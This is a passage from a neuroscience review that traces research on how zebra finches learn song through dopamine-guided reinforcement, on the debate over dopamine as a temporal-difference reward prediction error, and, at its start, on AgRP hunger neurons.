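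Sarah Bottjer and colleagues damaged parts of the loop in 1984, as did Constance Scharff and Nottebohm in 1991. Juveniles with this damage could not learn a proper song, but adults that had already learned one went on singing it almost unchanged. These experiments showed that birds need the loop mainly for learning, but not what it contributes while they learn. Finding that out took another decade and better recordings.

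### Timing and variation

In 2002 Richard Hahnloser and colleagues published recordings from HVC neurons in singing zebra finches. The neurons that project to RA were silent for nearly the whole song. *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits* describes each of these neurons as typically firing in a single burst, with different neurons bursting at different moments, so that together they mark time throughout the song.

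Learning is easier when each HVC neuron fires only one burst per song. Suppose a bird's third syllable is too low. If every HVC neuron fired throughout the song, strengthening one of a neuron's synapses to correct that syllable would alter the others too. With one burst per neuron, changing the synapses of the neurons that fire during the third syllable has little effect on the rest of the song.

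In 2005, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee explained why young birds sing so inconsistently in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*. When they inactivated LMAN with a drug, the juveniles' syllables and syllable order quickly became much more regular, and the effect was reversible. LMAN neurons that project to RA also fired differently from one song to the next. The brain evidently had a dedicated source of variation, so the juveniles were not simply clumsy. In 2008, Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues reported the complementary experiment, in which cutting the connection from HVC to RA made older birds babble again.

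LMAN also biases the song in particular directions. In 2007 Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard used a computer to monitor the pitch of one syllable in adult birds and play a burst of noise whenever the pitch was on the wrong side of a threshold. Within hours the birds shifted that syllable's pitch to avoid the noise, without changing the neighbouring syllables. Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee found in 2009 that inactivating LMAN reversed such a change if it was recent. LMAN thus pushes the song towards versions that have worked, and RA's other input, from HVC, takes over the change later.

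### Dopamine and singing errors

Variation helps only if the brain can tell better attempts from worse ones. In 1995 Kenji Doya and Terrence Sejnowski proposed that birds learn song by reinforcement, trying out variations and keeping those that bring their song closer to the one they memorized. In 2011 Fee and Jesse Goldberg suggested how synapses in Area X could do this.

1. Signals from LMAN happen to make a bird sing his third syllable slightly higher than usual.
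2. A copy of those signals reaches certain cells in Area X together with a burst from the HVC neurons that fire during the third syllable. The synapses from those HVC neurons stay briefly marked.
3. If the syllable sounded more like the tutor's than usual, extra dopamine arrives and strengthens the marked synapses. If it sounded less like the tutor's, dopamine falls and they weaken.
4. The next time the bird reaches the third syllable, the strengthened synapses activate the same cells more, and the loop pushes the pitch up.

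The proposal requires dopamine to vary with how well the bird has just sung. Researchers already knew that dopamine neurons in mammals signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the one it expects, but a finch practising alone gets no reward. In *Dopamine for performance evaluation*, Gadagkar describes how he and his colleagues looked for a similar signal in 2016. They recorded from midbrain neurons that send dopamine to Area X while adult finches sang. Half the times a bird sang a chosen syllable, a loudspeaker played a 50-millisecond snippet of a different syllable over it, to make it sound as if the bird had made a mistake.

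In 17 neurons, firing dropped after the distorted syllables and rose after the undistorted ones. The rise is more interesting, because nothing unusual had happened. Gadagkar and his colleagues reasoned that the birds had come to expect a mistake half the time, so a normal syllable was better than expected. They tested this by distorting a second syllable only 20% of the time. Undistorted versions of that syllable should have been less surprising, and they did produce a smaller rise.

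However, the birds were adults. The mistakes were also artificial, so the neurons may have been predicting an outside noise rather than judging the song. In 2022, Alison Duffy and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that the neurons' firing was also related to natural fluctuations in undistorted song.

Two groups had meanwhile used optogenetics to test whether dopamine could change an adult bird's song. One was Hisey, Kearney and Mooney (2018), who published *A common neural circuit mechanism for internally guided and externally reinforced forms of motor learning*, and the other was led by Lei Xiao. When they activated the dopamine fibres in Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the syllable's pitch rose over the following days. When they inhibited the fibres instead, the pitch fell. This is a good causal test because the theory predicts both that the pitch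 will change and in which direction.

Hisey and colleagues also worked with juveniles. In some birds they destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to Area X, and in others they blocked dopamine receptors there. The birds' songs stopped becoming more like the tutor's, so young birds need dopamine to copy a song. But removing dopamine for days or weeks cannot show that its fluctuations from one attempt to the next guide the learning. Showing that required measuring dopamine while juveniles practised.

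### Measuring dopamine in young birds

Two teams published such measurements in Nature on the same day in March 2025. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded six juvenile males between the ages of 61 and 100 days and followed 25 of their syllables. They gave cells in Area X the gene for a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. Software cut each syllable into four parts and measured 31 acoustic features in each part, for a total of 124 measurements per attempt.

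To score an attempt, the researchers calculated how far these numbers were from the bird's own adult version of the syllable, then compared this distance with the average for the previous 11 attempts. Suppose that average was 10 units. A new attempt at a distance of 8 would count as good. Two weeks later, when the average has fallen to 5, the same distance would count as bad.

Kasdin and colleagues compared each day's best tenth of attempts with its worst tenth. Dopamine was above the day's average after the best attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, and below it after the worst for all 25. The changes came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began, when the bird may already have been singing the next one, so the theory only works if synapses stay marked for a while.

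The dopamine signal also depended on expectation. It increased with the quality of the current attempt and decreased with the quality of earlier ones, so the attempt at a distance of 8 would produce different responses in the two weeks. The researchers chose 11 earlier attempts because that number predicted dopamine best, on average across the syllables.

They next asked whether dopamine predicted how the song would change. They took blocks of 150 consecutive attempts, found the acoustic change most closely associated with high dopamine, and checked whether the bird's later attempts that day moved in the same direction. On average they did, for as many as 600 attempts afterwards. When a song changed direction sharply, the dopamine signal matched the new direction and not the old one, which suggests that it wasn't just following an improvement already under way.

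Nature has since published an Author Correction to the paper. A mistake in converting sound files had cut off the loudest parts of the signal in 15.9% of the audio data. The team repeated all the analyses with the original recordings and reported that the conclusions stood. The correction also amended the text of the results, so some figures may differ slightly from those first published.

The other team, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues at Duke University, scored the song differently in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (2025). According to Qi's thesis on the same project, one neural network reduced a picture of each syllable to 32 numbers, and another used these to estimate the bird's age. A syllable sung by a 60-day-old bird might get an estimate of 57 or 64 days. The estimates varied widely within a day, but their average rose by about one day for each day the bird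 aged.

Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) reports that dopamine rose whenever the birds practised, however badly they sang, and rose further when they sang better than was typical for their age. The Columbia results from Kasdin and colleagues include decreases after poor attempts, but these are compatible with a rise every time the bird sings, because the researchers had subtracted each day's average response to a syllable.

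Qi and colleagues also found a second source of dopamine release. Inputs from the song's motor areas cause cells in Area X to release acetylcholine, which makes the dopamine fibres there release more dopamine. Recordings from the dopamine neurons' cell bodies in the midbrain alone, like those Gadagkar made in adults, could miss this. Drugs that blocked either chemical's action in Area X severely slowed learning, although the birds sang as much as before. Only dopamine tracked the quality of the song, so acetylcholine seems to be necessary for learning without carrying the evaluation. Nature corrected this paper too. According to the notice, reproduced in Briefly's *Author Correction*, two panels of a figure had matched some syllables' durations and loudness with the wrong dopamine recordings.

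Two laboratories with different scoring methods thus found much the same thing, which is reassuring, particularly as Kasdin and colleagues had only six birds. But both teams judged an attempt mainly by the bird's own development rather than by its similarity to the tutor's song. If dopamine reinforced a feature unrelated to the tutor's song, the bird's song would drift towards that feature, and attempts that contained it would look mature in hindsight. Kasdin and colleagues partly addressed this problem by examining moments when a juvenile was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to his own, and found more dopamine during attempts that included the element.

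Vikram Gadagkar, who led the Columbia team, told the Simons Foundation (*Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning*, 2025) that this was the first demonstration that dopamine mediates the learning of natural behaviours during development. The paper claims only that the data are consistent with dopamine causing the learning, and says that proof would require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables while a juvenile learns. That experiment would repeat in young birds what Hisey and Xiao did in adults.

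### Where learning first appears

Fee and Goldberg had predicted which synapses should change first. Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues tested the general idea in juvenile birds in *A synaptic locus of song learning* (2026). They used light and drugs to control particular synapses in the circuit that links the cortex-like song areas with the basal ganglia. They also trained software to classify each attempt at the song by whether it resembled the bird's earlier or later singing.

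When Schreiner and colleagues briefly switched off one set of synapses in the basal ganglia, the song reverted to a less mature version, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*. The most recent improvements must therefore have depended on those synapses. Over hours, the improvements became established elsewhere in the circuit. Andalman and Fee had seen a similar effect in adults, where inactivating LMAN undid only recent changes in pitch, but Schreiner and colleagues traced the effect to an earlier point in the loop.

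Briefly increasing activity in the basal ganglia made the birds learn faster and changed their songs permanently, but some songs became worse copies of the tutor's. More activity there evidently speeds up change without ensuring improvement, as one would expect if the song is evaluated elsewhere.

### The missing comparison

Nobody has shown how the brain produces that evaluation. Kasdin and colleagues write that it is unknown how neurons encode the tutor's song and how the circuits that send input to the dopamine neurons compare a bird's singing with that song.

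Researchers cannot say how the brain stores the memory of a song, but they have some clues. A forebrain area called NIf sends auditory signals to HVC, and a juvenile cannot memorise his father's song without this connection. Once he has the memory, he can complete his imitation without NIf. In 2019 Wenchan Zhao and colleagues implanted a memory by using light to control the connection between NIf and HVC, and this memory guided the syllables the birds later sang.

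*Excitatory and inhibitory synapse reorganization immediately after critical sensory experience in a vocal learner* reports that after a bird hears a tutor, excitatory synapses in HVC disappear and inhibitory ones quickly form. It proposes that birds memorise a song by eliminating synapses. Juveniles with fewer excitatory synapses also imitated better, which fits the proposal but is also consistent with synapses being lost through maturation or practice. The Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology's *Circuits of Birdsong* describes a project to find out how neural connections store a song, and says that researchers do not clearly understand how connections store even the simplest learned behaviours.

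HVC seems an unlikely place for the comparison. Hamaguchi, Tschida and colleagues (2014), in *Auditory synapses to song premotor neurons are gated off during vocalization in zebra finches*, recorded from inside HVC neurons while birds sang and found that distorting what the birds heard did not affect the neurons' synaptic activity. These neurons respond to sound at other times, so the brain appears to shut off their auditory input during singing, when the comparison would need it.

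The evidence on LMAN is mixed. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds*, found that some LMAN neurons in juveniles fired differently depending on how closely a syllable resembled the tutor's. They took this as a sign that LMAN helps to evaluate the song. But LMAN also influences what the bird sings, so these neurons could have fired differently because they were helping to produce the syllables, not evaluate them.

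In 2019, Kearney and colleagues separated these possibilities in adults by disrupting brain areas at different moments. Disrupting LMAN just before a bird sang the target syllable prevented him from learning to change its pitch, but disrupting it afterwards, when he heard the result, did not. Two areas that send signals to the dopamine neurons showed the reverse pattern. Activating one of them, which receives input from auditory areas, made birds avoid the pitch they had just sung, while activating the other made them repeat it. These two areas are better candidates for part of the evaluation, but the experiments used noise and artificial stimulation, and a juvenile comparing his song with a remembered tutor's may also rely on other circuits.

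An incomplete wiring diagram makes the search harder. Nottebohm and others traced the main pathways into and out of HVC decades ago, but researchers lacked good tools to identify which cell types those pathways contact. *Synaptic connectivity of sensorimotor circuits for vocal imitation in the songbird* provided much of this information in 2025. The researchers used light to activate fibres from four areas and recorded the responses of hundreds of neurons, covering the three types that carry signals out of HVC. They tested all 12 combinations of area and cell type and found, for example, that fibres from NIf directly excite all three types. The recordings came from slices of adult brain, so they do not show how the connections develop as a juvenile learns. They also cover only one of the song areas in detail.

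### Is reinforcement enough?

Even with a reliable evaluation, reinforcement may not be enough for learning a song, because it keeps only small changes that make the song slightly better. A finch controls his vocal organ with air pressure and muscle tension, and some combinations produce a mediocre syllable that any small change makes worse. A bird who learned only by reinforcement could get stuck singing that syllable.

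A computer model of the song system, published in 2026, has two features that help it avoid getting stuck on a song that is better than similar ones but not the best. First, the direct route from HVC to RA strengthens slowly, so the loop through the basal ganglia can explore for weeks before the song becomes fixed. Second, the synapses from HVC to the basal ganglia change at random overnight, which sometimes frees a song that is stuck. Each simulation ran 1,000 practice attempts a day for 60 simulated days. With the overnight changes, 93% of the simulations reached the best solution, and without them 60% did. A simpler version with one route and ordinary reinforcement succeeded less than a third of the time when its singing varied little. More variation helped it find good solutions but also made its finished song less accurate.

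Evidence from real birds gives the idea some support. Juveniles often sing worse in the morning than they did the evening before. Sébastien Derégnaucourt and colleagues found in 2005 that the juveniles whose songs deteriorated most overnight eventually made better copies of their tutor's song. Overnight changes in the basal ganglia would explain this, but other effects of sleep might too. The modellers predict larger synaptic changes on nights after a bird has learned little, which researchers could look for in juveniles.

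The simulated bird controlled only two quantities, and a standard optimisation method that gradually reduces random variation also did well on the same kind of problem. The result is therefore better evidence that reinforcement needs some help than that finches get that help in this particular way. The model also does not explain the hardest part, which is how a real bird's neurons compare its song with the tutor's. Instead, a formula scores each sound, in the most realistic version by comparing it directly with the tutor's syllable, and the score determines the simulated dopamine signal.

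The fifth milestone, computation explained, will not be reached until a model can derive the evaluation from known cells and connections. Parts of the circuit passed earlier milestones at very different times. The causal test for variation came in 2005, 29 years after Nottebohm's paper, and the one for dopamine in adults came in 2018, after 42 years. Researchers did not find the dopamine neurons that signal singing errors until 2016, and they have not yet identified all the cells that compare a juvenile's song with his tutor's. The case is therefore censored at 50 years in 2026, with even its second milestone incomplete.

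## Dopamine and reward prediction error, 1990s onward

Researchers who recorded dopamine in practising finches borrowed their theory from experiments on monkeys. In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz, a neurophysiologist, recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys working for fruit juice. Theorists noticed that the neurons' activity resembled one term in a formula that computers use to learn. Neuroscientists have since shown that activating these neurons at the right moment makes animals learn, but they still disagree about whether the formula is correct. In 2025 a laboratory at Harvard reported experiments suggesting how two types of neuron could carry out the calculation.

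### The temporal-difference error

Sutton and Barto's learning rule, temporal-difference (TD) learning, lets a learner correct its predictions before it knows how everything turns out. The learner keeps a running estimate of all the reward still to come, called the value, or V. At each moment it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives at that moment, V(now) is the current value, and V(next) is the value one step later. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. δ is positive when things turn out better than the learner predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then changes V(now) by a fraction of δ.

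Suppose a light comes on and a monkey gets juice worth 10 units two seconds later. The table shows the error at each point, with γ set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, juice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Waiting | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 |
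| Juice is due | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The error moves from the juice to the light because value spreads backwards in time. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 10 and the monkey corrects its values by a tenth of each error. The first drop raises the value of the moment just before it from 0 to 1. On the next trial, reaching that moment is a small improvement, so the value of the preceding moment rises to 0.1. After many trials the value reaches the light. It goes no further because the monkey cannot predict when the light will come on.

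### The match in monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the formula with recordings from monkeys that had to touch a lever when a small light came on to get juice. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its usual rate just when the juice would have come. Nothing in the room marked that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have been keeping time.

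The table shows these three patterns. The neurons also fired if a fully predicted drop of juice came half a second early or late. They responded the same way to apple as to juice, so their firing could reflect how good an event was compared with the prediction, but not what the event was. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the bursts.

The match had two gaps that became important later. Only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. The model also assumed that the brain has a separate signal, with its own value, for each moment after the light, but Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over time.

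### From correlation to cause

The recordings could not show that dopamine causes learning, because the neurons might only reflect errors that another part of the brain calculates and learns from. By 1997 there was some evidence against this possibility. Rats pressed a bar to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often choosing this over food, and animals learned more slowly to press a bar for food if a drug blocked their dopamine receptors. But the theory is about bursts and pauses lasting a fraction of a second, and a drug that acts throughout a session cannot test their timing. According to the review *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, the evidence remained largely correlative until optogenetics let researchers control dopamine neurons precisely enough to test the theory.

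*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) reported the first direct test. It relied on an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the light and a sound together before the food, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The TD explanation is that the light already predicts the food, so there is no error when the food arrives.

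Steinberg and colleagues used light to produce the dopamine error signal that is normally absent when a reward is expected. They rewarded rats after a pair of cues, the first of which already predicted the reward, and activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the reward arrived. *The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning* describes how the rats came to respond to the second cue, even though the first would normally have blocked them from learning about it. This is a strong causal test because the theory predicts both when the extra dopamine should matter and what the rats should learn from it.

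*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that in 2016 C. Y. Chang and colleagues briefly inhibited dopamine neurons and found that this mimicked a negative prediction error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two pictures. Both were followed by juice, but only one was also followed by optogenetic stimulation of the monkeys' dopamine neurons. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys preferred the picture paired with stimulation, and their dopamine neurons responded to it more strongly.

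### Error or value?

The stimulation in the blocking experiment could have made the rats learn by acting as a prediction error or by making the food seem better. Unblocking alone cannot show which happened, because adding 5 units to r in the formula has exactly the same effect on δ as adding 5 units to δ.

*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020) tested whether learning in mice depends on dopamine's signal of predicted value or its signal of prediction error. Dopamine activity reflected the predicted value of a choice before the outcome and the prediction error afterwards, so the researchers altered the activity either when the mice saw a picture or when they received water. Learning depended on the error signal, not the predicted value signal. In a commentary in *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) write that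 a new study confirms that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, and not simply by making the reward seem more valuable.

Even if dopamine acts as a prediction error, the error may not be about value. A rat can learn that a light is good, but it can also learn that the light means a particular sound is coming, even if the sound is neither good nor bad. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments, some with rewards and some without, in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons. The rats associated the cues that came before the stimulation with whatever came next, but the cues did not gain value. This is hard to reconcile with the 1997 formula, in which the error can only change values.

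Behaviour is also a problematic measure of what an animal has learned. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026, preprint) uses data analysis and models to argue that dopamine also directly affects an animal's response to a cue. If so, when a mouse licks more for a cue after a change in dopamine, experimenters cannot assume that it values the cue more.

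### How the brain might calculate the error

According to Schultz and colleagues, a circuit that uses a TD error must receive information about reward, measure how the prediction of reward is changing, add the two, and send the result to the cells that make the prediction. Their model assumed that the change in prediction had already been computed when it reached the dopamine neurons. The exact mechanism remained unclear for decades, partly because dopamine neurons receive input from so many brain areas.

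*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, proposes that two types of neuron do most of the computation for this kind of learning. The first type is dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain. They send axons to the second type, D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the basal ganglia. D1 neurons, which have the D1 type of dopamine receptor, connect back to the dopamine neurons, forming a loop.

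The researchers first tested the path from dopamine to D1 neurons. Natural rewards activate many parts of the brain, so they paired a smell with optogenetic stimulation of dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens instead of giving the mice water. Over time, the D1 neurons responded more strongly to the smell, and the dopamine neurons developed activity resembling TD errors.

They then tested the return path by stimulating D1 neurons in mice that had not been trained. D1 neurons are inhibitory, so one might expect the dopamine neurons to fall silent. Instead, they fired a burst, and inhibition followed shortly afterwards. This sequence can turn a value into a TD error. Suppose a smell raises the D1 neurons' activity from 0 to 10 and it stays there:

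1. The rise excites the dopamine neurons at once, so they fire a burst.
2. The delayed inhibition arrives and cancels the continuing excitation, so the dopamine neurons return to their usual rate.
3. When the reward is due, the D1 neurons' activity falls back to 0. The excitation stops at once but the inhibition lasts a little longer, so the dopamine neurons' firing dips.
4. If the reward arrives, its own excitation cancels the dip.

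The dopamine neurons therefore respond to changes in value, as in the table for the monkey. In the untrained mice, they followed the TD error of whatever pattern the researchers imposed on the D1 neurons, so the circuit can apparently calculate this error before the animal has been trained.

Campbell and colleagues also suggest that the balance of excitation and inhibition sets the discount factor, γ. If excitation is 90% as strong as inhibition, γ is 0.9 per step, and a reward ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its full value. At 99%, it would be worth 90%. Differences in this balance might help explain why some animals are more impatient than others.

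Outside researchers were impressed by the study but named several limits in a June news report, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026). Nathaniel Daw of Princeton University called it "a really beautiful study" but said it was still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value and where the error signals go. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham noted that the mice were awake, so other brain areas could have contributed. The study measured changes in the animals' facial expressions, and he thought showing a change in their choices would strengthen the case. He was also unsure how well the findings would apply to mice in more natural settings.

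The loop may also leave out an important part of the prediction, the range of possible rewards. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* found that neurons in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, represent this range as well as the average. D1 neurons mainly represented the upper end of the range, and another type, D2 neurons, the lower end. A circuit with only D1 neurons would have trouble distinguishing a safe reward from a gamble with the same upper end.

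### Looking back from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, thinks dopamine instead signals that an event is important enough to be worth explaining. In his theory, an animal looks back in memory for the cause of such an event. He gives the example of someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant, works out that the restaurant was probably to blame, and avoids it afterwards.

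This kind of learning can still produce predictions. Suppose a mouse hears 40 tones in an hour and gets 20 drops of sugar water, 18 of them just after a tone. Looking back, a tone came before 90% of the drops. Looking forward, a drop followed 45% of the tones. The mouse can get from the first figure to the second with Bayes' rule:

0.90 × 20 ÷ 40 = 0.45

The advantage is that important events are usually rarer than possible cues, so the mouse doesn't have to make predictions from everything it sees and hears.

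In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues turned this idea into a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In simulations, ANCCR reproduced many of the classic results, including blocking and unblocking, so the monkey recordings and Steinberg's experiment can't rule it out. The researchers therefore designed 11 tests for which ANCCR and simple TD models make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The table lists five of these tests.

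| Test | Prediction of simple TD models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice new to sugar water get drops at random times | Dopamine response to the drops is largest at first | The response grew in every mouse |
| The gaps between the drops vary | Larger response after a short gap | Larger response after a long gap |
| A tone comes 3 seconds before each drop | Response to the tone grows in step with licking before the drop | The response appeared long before the licking |
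| The delay increases from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | No significant change |
| The drops stop | Response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | The response remained well after they stopped |

The first result is the hardest for the TD account to explain. A completely unpredicted reward should produce the largest error, so the response should only have decreased from there. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so apparently they were not just learning that they liked sugar.

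### Replies to the challenge

In an essay in The Transmitter, *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Uchida replied that Jeong and colleagues had tested only fairly simple TD models. He also described results that he thinks ANCCR cannot explain. In 2020 his group put mice in a virtual corridor with a reward at the end and sometimes teleported them forwards or backwards. Dopamine briefly rose after a forward jump and fell after a backward one, as expected if it follows changes in value. Jeong and colleagues had claimed that their model reproduced this experiment, but Uchida's group ran their code and disagreed. Uchida added that when a reward fails to arrive, dopamine falls further if the reward was 90% likely than if it was 10% likely, and that ANCCR can reproduce this only with additional assumptions.

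The most direct reply was an experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), also from Uchida's laboratory. Mice first learned that an odour, A, was followed by water 75% of the time. The researchers then gave two groups the same amount of extra water when odour A was absent. The extra water came without warning in one group and after a new odour, C, in the other. Half of all the water now followed odour A in both groups, so mice that learned by looking back from the water should have reached the same conclusion about odour A in either group.

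Mice that got the extra water without warning licked less for odour A, while the others licked as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but it fell less in the mice whose licking didn't change.

TD learning can explain the difference if the time between trials has its own value. Suppose odour A has a value of 8 and waiting has a value of 1. Odour A then produces a prediction error of 7. Extra water delivered without a cue makes waiting more valuable, and if the value of waiting rises to 4, the error falls to 4. When odour C precedes the extra water, odour C gains most of the value and waiting gains little, so the error at odour A stays close to 7.

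Qian and colleagues had to choose the right version of TD learning, however. A version with no value between trials predicted no change in either group. Another assumed that the mice could time the whole task perfectly, and predicted a fall in both. The versions differ in what counts as a separate situation, or state, for the mouse. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri argues that this is the theory's main weakness, because if researchers can choose new states whenever a version fails, no experiment can prove the theory wrong. He accepts that most individual results fit some version, but knows of no single version that explains them all.

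Researchers have long argued over dopamine "ramps". In 2013 researchers reported that dopamine rises steadily as animals approach a reward they fully expect, when the temporal-difference (TD) error should be zero. Samuel Gershman of Harvard showed that the error can ramp up if value climbs more and more steeply near the goal. Namboodiri replies that errors near the goal should raise the earlier values until the ramp disappears, so sustaining the ramp requires a mechanism that the original theory did not have.

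Qian and colleagues partly answer the complaint about states. They trained artificial neural networks by TD learning without specifying the states, and the networks developed states similar to those in the best hand-designed model. This makes the choice of states look less arbitrary, although it doesn't show that mice use the same ones. In *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, Starkweather and Uchida review evidence that when an animal is unsure what state it is in, its dopamine neurons calculate the error from the probabilities of the different states. They say it is unclear how the brain works out those probabilities.

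In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme said his group had repeated Namboodiri's tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, though it had not yet published the work. He thought the original tests might refute one such model but fell far short of refuting the whole class. Gershman said he would drop the theory "on a dime" if the evidence were compelling enough, but that so far it was not.

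The TD account has better predicted sudden changes in value, and the new circuit experiment gives it a plausible mechanism. Namboodiri told Mesa, however, that the circuit findings do not completely rule out his model, which also subtracts a previous value from a current one. Uchida's laboratory produced the circuit, teleport and odour experiments, and Namboodiri's produced ANCCR and the 11 tests, so an experiment designed jointly by the two sides would be more persuasive than another from either.

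### Other jobs for dopamine

Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington of the Janelia Research Campus object to a different part of the theory. In TD learning, an animal learns how valuable things are and chooses its actions accordingly. In their alternative, policy learning, it adjusts its actions directly, without first learning values. A mouse that happened to lick a little earlier and got more water would lick earlier next time. In their 2023 model, dopamine sets the size of each adjustment.

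They argue that this is a better fit than the standard model for how individual mice learn. It also explains why dopamine neurons in well-trained mice still respond to rewards, though less strongly, when the TD error should have disappeared. Dudman compares learning to steering a boat, where large corrections near the right course cause overshooting. Paton thinks the two kinds of learning could operate in different parts of the brain.

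Other results suggest that dopamine responds to more than reward. The Transmitter reports that Erin Calipari's group at Vanderbilt University found dopamine release after foot shocks as well as rewards, with the highest levels after new stimuli, and proposed in 2022 that dopamine tracks novelty. Schultz and colleagues had also seen responses to novelty, but most stimuli stopped producing them after a few presentations. In 2023 Nicolas Tritsch's group found that dopamine fluctuates so much in mice sitting still that the increase after a reward is hard to distinguish from the background, which might also be true for the neurons receiving the dopamine.

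Dopamine neurons also differ more from one another than the early recordings suggested. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Daw and colleagues published recordings from mice making decisions in a virtual maze. Some dopamine neurons responded to things the mice saw, others to movement or the demands of the task. Daw had expected the standard theory to explain the data easily and later said, "I was just so blinded." Researchers have found dopamine neurons elsewhere in the brain that respond to threats but not to rewards.

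Daw, Witten and colleagues responded in 2024 with a revised model in which each dopamine neuron receives information about only some features of the world, so it calculates an error from those features. Together, the neurons can still produce the full error. Dudman objects that the model fits the recordings only qualitatively.

This variety rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which all dopamine neurons send the same signal. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the signal looks most like a reward prediction error in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Even if the theory were limited to that pathway, it would still have to account for the results of Jeong and colleagues, who made their measurements there.

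### Dates and disputes

Researchers found the dopamine neurons before anyone asked whether they signalled a TD error. Schultz and his colleagues had published recordings of the neurons' responses by 1990. Theorists, including Montague and Dayan, presented early versions of the idea at conferences in 1992 and 1993. Montague, Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski published it in full in 1996, after what the Cognitive Neuroscience Society says were seven rejections. The first milestone, "question posed", is dated here to 1996 because that year's paper connected a worked-out theory to recordings and made new predictions.

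The fourth milestone, passing a causal test, came 17 years later, in 2013. Researchers don't seriously dispute the unblocking result, but they disagree about whether the rats learned a value or an association between events.

The second and third milestones are harder to date because the dopamine neurons are only part of the circuit. Researchers must also identify the cells that supply the prediction and show how those cells affect the dopamine neurons. The 2025 preprint, which appeared 29 years after the question was posed, is the best candidate for both milestones, although the source of the information about reward is still unidentified.

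The case is better treated as censored at 30 years in 2026, with the fifth milestone, computation explained, not yet reached. A supporter of TD learning could also date that milestone to 2025, because the dopamine neurons followed the predicted error when the researchers imposed new patterns on the D1 neurons. That seems premature while the work is a preprint and ANCCR remains a serious rival. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the TD framework significantly or to abandon it. If they abandon it, the 2013 experiment will still show that brief bursts of dopamine can cause learning, but another theory will have to explain what the circuit computes.

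## AgRP neurons and hunger, 1997 onward

Researchers studying hunger found that a small group of neurons, named after the peptide AgRP, became active when a mouse ran short of energy. Killing these neurons made mice stop eating, and switching them on made well-fed mice gorge themselves. Researchers never had a formula for hunger like the one behind the dopamine theory, and for years these results seemed to make one unnecessary. In 2015, three laboratories recorded from the neurons in awake mice and found that their activity dropped sharply as soon as food appeared, before the mice had eaten any. This contradicted the obvious interpretation of the earlier experiments, that the neurons fire until the animal has eaten enough.

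### Finding the cells

AgRP neurons lie in the arcuate nucleus, part of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. Cansell, Denis and colleagues (2012), in *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance*, put their number at about 1,000. The blood-brain barrier is leaky there, so hormones reach these cells easily. Ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, activates them. Leptin, which comes from fat tissue, inhibits them, as does insulin.

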